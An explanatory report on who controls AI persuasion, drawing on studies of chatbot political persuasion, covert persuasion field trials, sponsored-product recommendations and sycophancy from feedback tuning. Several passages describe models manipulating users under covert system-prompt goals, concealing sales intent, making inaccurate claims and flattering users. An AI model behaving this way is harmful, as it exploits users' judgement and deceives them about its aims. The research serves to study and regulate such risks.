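# Who controls persuasion and mind-shaping technologies: firms, states or AI systems

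## What are mind-shaping technologies, and when does persuasion become manipulation?

Mind-shaping technologies are those that can change a person's beliefs, preferences or mental states. Most do so with words or by selecting what the person sees; a few act on the brain directly. They include the ranked feeds of social media, targeted advertising, chatbots, AI companions, and devices that record or stimulate neural activity. Private firms build most of these systems, and advertisers, political campaigns and governments use them on the public. Some AI systems also influence people in ways nobody planned. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

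Influencing people at scale is older than computers. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age*, an essay on the rules of persuasion, describes how Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, hired women to smoke in New York's 1929 Easter parade, linking cigarettes with women's emancipation. Exaggerated fear of hidden influence is old too. In the 1970s US regulators declared subliminal messages in advertisements illegal, although according to the essay the scare was mostly a hoax. Computers have added detailed data about each person and, more recently, the ability to hold a conversation.

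### The technologies and what they act on

A ranked feed is a list of posts, videos or products that software orders differently for each user. It changes what information a person sees. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), a survey of persuasive AI, describes how firms often tune this software, known as a recommender system, to raise a single measure such as purchases or time spent on the service. The selection can affect users even if no item in the feed contains a falsehood or makes an argument.

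Targeted advertising works through both information and emotion. Advertisers combine records of browsing, purchases and location to choose who sees a message and when. *Online Manipulation* (2019), a law-review article, opens with journalists' reports that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure"; Facebook denied this. *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* describes many targeting techniques as more illusion than reality.

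Chatbots offer reasons and can answer objections to them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) identifies this two-way exchange as a new source of risk, because a system can adjust its approach to each reply and move a user by small steps over a long conversation. In probably the largest public experiment so far, chatbots shifted political attitudes by around 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026).

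AI companions are chatbots with the persona of a friend or partner, and they work mainly on users' emotions. The developers of Xiaoice, a companion that began at Microsoft in Asia, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. Burtell and Woodside report that the developers' in-house study found an average of 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. They also cite interviews in which users of Replika, a similar product, said they quite quickly felt comfortable telling it intimate things.

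Brain devices measure neural activity or change it. Headsets with electrodes record electrical signals through the scalp, and software can use these signals to estimate rough states such as drowsiness. Other devices send current or magnetic pulses into brain tissue. Doctors treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease with implanted electrodes and depression with magnetic coils. Recording by itself doesn't change anyone's mind, but another system could use the neural data to choose or time a message.

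### How developers make and steer a language model

Today's chatbots and AI companions run on language models, which are programs that take in text and estimate what comes next. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right fragment more likely. After this is repeated over trillions of fragments, the model can write fluently. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that models also learn both persuasive and manipulative language from internet text, without any designer wanting the manipulative kind.

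The company then tunes the model's behaviour in a stage called post-training. In one common method, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that earn high ratings. El-Sayed and colleagues note that tuning on human feedback can promote sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because raters reward answers they like, even when those are inaccurate. Such tuning can also improve accuracy. Burtell and Woodside report that it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from about 29% to 59%.

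The last method is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the service's operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It changes what the model does without changing the model's internal numbers. For example, a lender could rent a general-purpose model and instruct it to help customers and recommend the lender's own two-year loan, while a debt charity could instruct the same model to talk people out of borrowing.

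*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that a model behaved manipulatively when its system prompt called for it. The experiment involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read one-sided information cards. One system prompt gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. The other gave it the covert goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A buyer who knows only which model a service runs on therefore knows rather little about how that service will treat people.

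### Suppliers, deployers, targets and four kinds of control

In the loan example, the AI company is the supplier, which builds and maintains the influencing system. The lender is the deployer, which directs the system at people for a purpose. The customer is the target, whose beliefs, preferences or mental state the system may change. One firm can be both supplier and deployer, as when a social media platform builds ranking software and uses it on its own users. An advertiser who buys access to the platform's targeting tools also becomes a deployer. Being a target is not necessarily harmful, and some people pay for apps that prompt them to exercise.

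Controlling such a system can mean building, directing, inspecting or stopping it. Building it means choosing the training data, ratings and objective, which determine how the system behaves by default. Directing it means choosing its purpose and audience, which a deployer does through a system prompt, a ranking rule or an advertising brief. Inspecting it means seeing the instructions and conversations and measuring how they affect people. Stopping it means switching it off, cutting off a deployer or forcing a change.

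In the loan chatbot example, these powers are divided unevenly. The AI company builds the model and can end the lender's access to it. The lender directs the chatbot and can take it down. A regulator may be able to halt the sales but unable to see the prompt or the transcripts unless the law or the lender gives it access. The customer can do little more than close the window. Of the four powers, inspection is usually the scarcest. Carroll and colleagues observe that outsiders can hardly study a working recommender system without its owner's permission, and that owners seldom give it because the findings might embarrass them.

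The model has no legal power over anyone. But when it is told only to "increase loan applications," it chooses the tactics. In practice, it then holds part of the power to direct the persuasion, without anyone directing each sentence.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is changing someone's mind or conduct through communication. Rational persuasion uses reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Some writers, including Simon, use the word "persuasion" only for this kind. Coercion leaves the person no acceptable alternative, as when a lender threatens to freeze a customer's account unless she signs. Deception causes false beliefs and is, on most accounts, a form of manipulation.

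Manipulation is harder to define. Roughly, it is influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement, often without the person noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. Philosophers have tried to say what these tactics have in common since at least the 1970s, but they have not agreed on a definition. Three proposals matter most for technology.

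Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Influence is covert when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In their view, the deepest harm is to the target's autonomy, and it occurs even when the target loses no money.

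The philosopher Robert Noggle explains manipulation in terms of error. In 1996 he described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. Nagging was hard to explain on this view, because a nagged person may have no false beliefs or unfitting emotions. His 2025 "Mistake Account" therefore adds another kind of error, giving in against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether manipulative pressure always works that way.

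El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define an AI system's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to impair the person's decision-making. Rationally persuasive output relies instead on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, in terms the audience can follow, so a correct explanation in credit jargon that baffles the customer would not qualify. Under this definition, manipulation can be open and unintended. The definition also distinguishes harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Honest advice can still end badly, for example when the chatbot does not know that the customer is about to lose her job.

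### One loan, four conversations

The customer needs 2,000 euros to repair her car. In the plain offer, the chatbot states the interest rate and total cost, says it works for the lender and mentions that a credit union may be cheaper. In the false deadline, it falsely claims that the rate expires tonight. In the timed offer, everything it says is true and the loan is the cheapest she can get, but the software has inferred from her spending which evening she will be most anxious and holds the offer back until then. In the open guilt trip, the chatbot tells her that its job is to sell her the loan, then repeats that a good mother would not drive her children in an unsafe car.

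The definitions give these verdicts when applied to the four conversations:

| Conversation | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| False deadline | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Timed offer | Manipulation | Probably not | Unclear |
| Open guilt trip | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

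The accounts differ on the timed offer because the customer makes no evident mistake. Her beliefs are true, her worry fits her circumstances and the loan suits her. But she would probably feel used if she learned why the message arrived when it did, and only the covertness view explains that feeling well.

Blatant guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be covert, because in ordinary speech they are a standard example of manipulation even though the pressure is visible. Defenders of the view reply that a person who can see the pressure can weigh it like any other fact, so if she yields she has merely acted on a bad reason. That reply is fair for a single conversation with a pushy relative, but less convincing for software that can repeat the appeal every evening at almost no cost.

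The guilt trip could also arise without anyone at the lender writing it, if the lender tuned its chatbot on completed applications and appeals to parental guilt happened to produce more of them. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between incentive and intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training, but they attribute intent to it only if it can be understood as planning how the behaviour serves an objective. The chatbot would have the incentive, but it is much less certain that it would have anything like intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does not require intent for an AI system's communication to count as manipulative, though it concedes that its definition may be too broad.

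The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a middle course. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he defines manipulation as influencing someone without regard for whether the method reveals good reasons to them. The encyclopedia also raises a related possibility that fits the loan case better because it places the fault with people, here the lender, which rewarded completed applications without caring how the chatbot obtained them.

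### What a lawmaker has to choose

An enforcer has to prove each condition in a legal definition of manipulation. If the law requires covertness, the lender can add a line disclosing what the chatbot is doing and continue the guilt trip. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire in some cases. Covertness is also difficult to measure. Users may misunderstand how a system works, and Carroll and colleagues point out that asking users whether it influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes.

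A rule that requires intent covers a lender who wrote the guilt trip into a prompt, but not one whose chatbot picked it up in training. A rule that requires harm, which is the main approach in EU law according to Akbulut and colleagues, involves comparing what happened with what the customer would otherwise have done. That rule allows the timed offer because she got a good loan.

That leaves the tactics themselves, which testers can count before a product reaches the public. But in the Google DeepMind experiment, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A ban on tactics would therefore cover partly different systems from a ban on results. The company's 2024 definition has no intent condition, but its 2026 paper describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason, even though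 its count of tactics does not test for deliberateness. A statute that copied the word "deliberately" would raise the problem of intent again.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice, since one conversation often contains both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence and also shames the client about her body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is enough for a legal right against the forms of manipulation that most deserve regulation. Naming specific practices also shows which inspection powers the law must grant. An inspector could detect a false deadline from the lender's transcripts and rate sheets, but to detect the timed offer she would need the data and the rule used to choose the evening.

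## How much can AI change what people believe and do?

Chatbots have shifted political attitudes by ten points in experiments, but most of that shift disappears within months. Researchers paid the participants, and there is far less evidence on how AI affects opinions when people are free to ignore it.

In most of the experiments, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points could mean that everybody moved by ten points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the others didn't move. It does not mean that a tenth of the participants changed sides.

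### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with adults in the UK. They report 76,977 participants, but Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many probably took part more than once. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine minutes.

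Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. Conversations moved people further than messages did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A short written message therefore achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from interaction. In their experiment, neither conversation nor tailoring did much better than a single generic message.

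The two studies agree on tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This counts against the fear, common since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that personal data is the key to changing minds. But the researchers only tested whether data improves an argument. They did not test whether it helps a deployer choose the best time to make the argument, as in the timed loan offer, or what a companion app could do with months of confidences.

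Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also developed their own persuasion tuning, in which the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the most promising. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about six points to about nine, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. A company that restricts access to its largest model therefore doesn't prevent others from building a persuasive one.

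The researchers also randomly varied the model's strategy. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques well regarded by psychologists and campaigners did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

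Many of those claims were wrong. The team checked 466,769 of them, using a language model and professional fact-checkers, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Perhaps a model that has to produce more claims runs out of accurate ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a model to be truthful sharply reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories.

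### Voters in three elections

A preference between two famous candidates should be harder to change than opinions on policy, which many people hold loosely. Hause Lin, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature* by randomly assigning voters to chat with a model promoting one side or the other. They repeated the experiment in three countries, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

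More than 2,000 people in the United States took part in an experiment before the 2024 presidential election. Talking for about six minutes with a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. One plausible reason Americans moved less is that they had already heard so much about Donald Trump.

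The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand told the news agency AFP that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants and about one in 25 Americans switched (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He added that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. The participants were online gig workers who knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI.

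Here too, much of the effect came from facts and evidence. It fell by more than half when the researchers barred the chatbots from using them, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. Most of the claims the team checked were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand attributes this to the models' training data, because several studies have found right-leaning material online to be less accurate on average. True statements can also mislead if the model leaves out facts that hurt its candidate.

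### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI was on average about as persuasive as humans in a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, though results varied widely between models and formats (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human opponents. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

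The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations. The best performers could win £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

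| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 human persuaders outperformed the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

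Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

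A second test capped the AI at roughly human length and speed. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the cap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

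So the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. The test limited length and speed together, so we can't separate their effects, and the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across 13 group averages. Still, the AI only tied at human speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models have found some hidden way to influence the human mind. The result also gives a reason to doubt that the AI would have the same lead over the telephone, where a listener can't take in 294 words in a second.

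The volume of claims leaves listeners vulnerable, because inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). If listeners can't filter out false claims themselves, accuracy depends on the supplier and the deployer.

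### Petitions and donations

In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, which take more commitment than saying one agrees. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, a chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, the canvassers were typing to strangers, which is probably not how fundraisers work best, and the participants were giving away money they had only just received.

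*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions, on causes including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The results are shares of people, unlike the attitude results. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

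The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero. The researchers could have missed a moderate relationship, because they had few combinations to compare and the effects on signing varied little. But the results for individual strategies also suggest that what changes opinions best may not be what gets the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Mixing all the techniques got the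 most signatures, adding 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did. A chatbot that changes no minds can therefore still help a campaign a good deal if it gets sympathisers to act. A safety test that measures only attitudes could also miss the models that are best at prompting action. However, signing a petition takes only a minute or two, and none of these experiments measured actual votes.

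### How quickly the effect fades

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 19-model study retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect. In the American part of the *Nature* study, about a third remained. Rand described such lasting effects as comparatively rare in social science.

Little of the persuasive effect remains after several months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI systems five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of the human conversations, initially 7.3 points, was now 0.4 and indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what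 they gave.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but it is the longest available for this kind of persuasion. Because the effect fades, a campaign that held its conversations in the last week before a vote would keep much more of it than one that held them months earlier. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which matters a lot because people use this technology every day.

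### When nobody has agreed to be persuaded

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most of this research measures attitude change under enforced exposure. Researchers pay the participants to take part, and the chatbot has their attention from the start.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment that comes closer to ordinary use. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first received a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second received an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

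Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla translates these figures into 1 and 21 percentage points on a policy question with two possible answers. The 21 isn't comparable with the roughly 13 points that AI achieved on the agreement scale in the contest with debaters, because it describes how many people choose each answer. The two results are probably close in standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 28, an effect of 0.36 equals about ten points. Kalla's experiment therefore supports the earlier findings about open conversations but casts doubt on how often such conversations would happen.

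He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a campaign that has to find willing listeners, but less clearly so for covert influence in general. The experiment covered one economic policy, and the chatbot could argue only when the user raised it. The experiment's estimate presumably averages over people who discussed the policy often and those who hardly mentioned it, so it reflects both how often the chatbot had a chance to argue and how well it argued.

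### The sceptics' case

Kalla's result fits an argument that sceptics had already been making. Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing an existing view is harder still. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume fairly little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that lasting change in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept the point about attention. The conversations in their contest with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, which they say would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

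Opponents also respond. The *Nature* chatbots were persuasive for either side, so if two campaigns have similar models and reach the same voters, their effects should largely cancel out. An experiment in which each person hears only one advocate can't measure this.

Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency could have the technology. This counts somewhat against the idea that people can't resist AI persuasion, but less against the idea that it has small effects, because a shift of half a percentage point would not be noticeable in an election result.

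The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how difficult it is to measure AI's effect on voters. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA, in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, reports that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about 50,000 dollars in 2024 to more than 187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the advertisements, but the Democrats won in a landslide, as many polls had predicted. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but nobody knows how the races would have gone without the advertisements. The advertisements were also mostly altered or invented images and video, so their effect may differ from that of a chatbot that answers objections.

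### Campaign texts and the price of a voter

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that gave language models approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to record their concerns and sometimes to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI." He said using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

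AI systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, but getting people to reply is difficult. One firm sent about 3 million texts and had about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages. Probably few of these resembled a 15-minute argument about policy. CBS News describes campaigns' use of AI to text voters as still experimental. Most states do not require a campaign to disclose that an AI is writing.

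*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses two survey experiments and a simulation of real campaigning to estimate the cost of persuading a voter, who must first receive a message and then accept it. Simon reports the result as 48 to 75 dollars per persuaded voter with AI, compared with 100 dollars with traditional methods. A campaign with a million dollars would therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, and 10,000 without it. The saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of AI-written messages might suggest, probably because reaching a voter costs about the same whether a person or a model writes the message.

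### Reach multiplied by effect

Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the impact of digital content on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on how much it persuades each person who sees it. A calculation using Kalla's two effect estimates and assumed shares of voters illustrates this.

| Type of influence | Share of voters reached (assumed) | Effect on each (points) | Average over all voters (points) |
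|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 2% | 21 | 0.42 |
| Eight weeks of covert influence | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |

The covert method has the larger total effect because it reaches 30 times as many people, although its effect per person is 21 times smaller. In a referendum, a shift of 0.6 points would change the gap between the two sides by 1.2 points if it lasted until the vote. The 2% assumption may be too high. The texting firm's ratio of conversations to messages is about 1.2%, which would reduce the first total to about 0.25 points.

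Reach also varies much more than skill does. In the contest with debaters, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as a random online worker, but hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, several thousand times as many as the texting firm reached. A campaign that rents a very persuasive AI still depends on phone networks, platforms and voters' patience to reach people. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people talking to its model, and it can decide which positions the model will argue for. Directing the system, one of the several powers that make up control, is therefore most useful to whoever also owns the channel.

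The ranking in the table is fragile. The covert method comes out ahead only if its true effect exceeds 0.7 points. Kalla's figure of one point is rounded and could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so the covert total could lie between 0.3 and 0.9, even before allowing for chance. The size of the gap also depends on the unit, since the covert total is one and a half times the open one in points but almost three times in standard deviations. Finally, Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a real operator would push everyone in the same direction, including the many who already agreed.

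The larger problem is that the result could be due to chance. Kalla's abstract gives no margin of error, but the size of the experiment allows a rough estimate. With three equal groups, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of about 0.09 standard deviations either way, more than twice the effect he found. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it, perhaps considerably. Without that adjustment, an experiment would need more than 13,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Until someone runs one, it will remain unclear whether covert persuasion on this scale has no effect, even if it reaches 60% of voters, or enough to decide a close vote.

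## How do firms profit from influencing their users?

Firms profit from influence in two main ways. They sell advertisers access to people who are making a decision, and they keep people on a service longer to show them more advertisements or sell them a subscription. Social media companies did both before today's chatbots existed, and people still cite two episodes from those years as proof of how well such influence works.

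### Emotional contagion and Cambridge Analytica

In January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. It showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer, the company researcher who led the experiment, later said Facebook had worried that friends' negativity might put people off visiting the site, so its interest was partly commercial. When Kramer and two colleagues published the results in 2014, the lack of consent caused an outcry.

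The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, smaller even than Kalla's 0.034 for covert chatbot persuasion. The researchers replied that, on a network of Facebook's size, an effect this small would still alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed to hold up to 5,000 pieces of data on each of some 230 million Americans and to target them by personality. Some of its data came from a quiz app. Around 300,000 people used the app, and through them it collected information on up to 87 million Facebook users. After a three-year investigation, the UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available methods, that some of its staff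 had doubted its claims, and that it had played no part in the Brexit campaign beyond early enquiries. People's data was misused, but nobody has shown that the personality targeting worked.

### A chatbot that recommends books

Facebook and Google mostly place advertisements next to the content people came to see, while a chatbot can promote a product within its own advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much difference that makes.

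Researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

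| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

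Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the 4.4-point gap between the two could be due to chance. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people. The five models didn't differ reliably.

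The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but their most effective tactic may have been to play down the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model added caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. The models rarely made up claims outright. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may partly reflect the kinds of conversation in which the models used them. If the tactics did influence people's choices, checking a chatbot's claims for accuracy would miss much of the problem, because a dull description of a rival book can be true.

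The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also a little less secure because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people. Still, more than half of those who saw the labels chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned from the label that the book was sponsored but did not come to see the chatbot's advice as a sales pitch.

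The models that had to hide their intent toned down their descriptions and lost about 60% of the advantage that open persuasion had over neutral placement. The remaining advantage was still substantial, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

The effects would probably be smaller for expensive purchases, such as laptops, because most participants evidently didn't care much which book they had picked. After choosing, they could take one dollar instead of their book, and more than 60% of every group did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real advertiser could have a larger effect by promoting products that suited the customer.

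A high price doesn't always protect people from sponsored recommendations when an AI model chooses for them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. More encouragingly, the paper itself found that a short user request, about 30 tokens (word fragments) long, defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models, though users have to suspect a problem before they think to ask.

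### How ChatGPT's advertising works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. These advertisements are much closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment than to the persuasive chatbot. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, a system separate from the chat model picks the advertisement, which normally appears below the answer with a label. By default the model can't see the advertisement, and advertisers can't change what the model writes.

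OpenAI chooses which advertisements to show in ChatGPT based on the current conversation and general details such as location. If the user allows personalisation, it can also use past chats and details ChatGPT has stored about her. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a prompt that asks users to opt in to this first. Only the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, carry advertisements. OpenAI excludes accounts it believes belong to under-18s.

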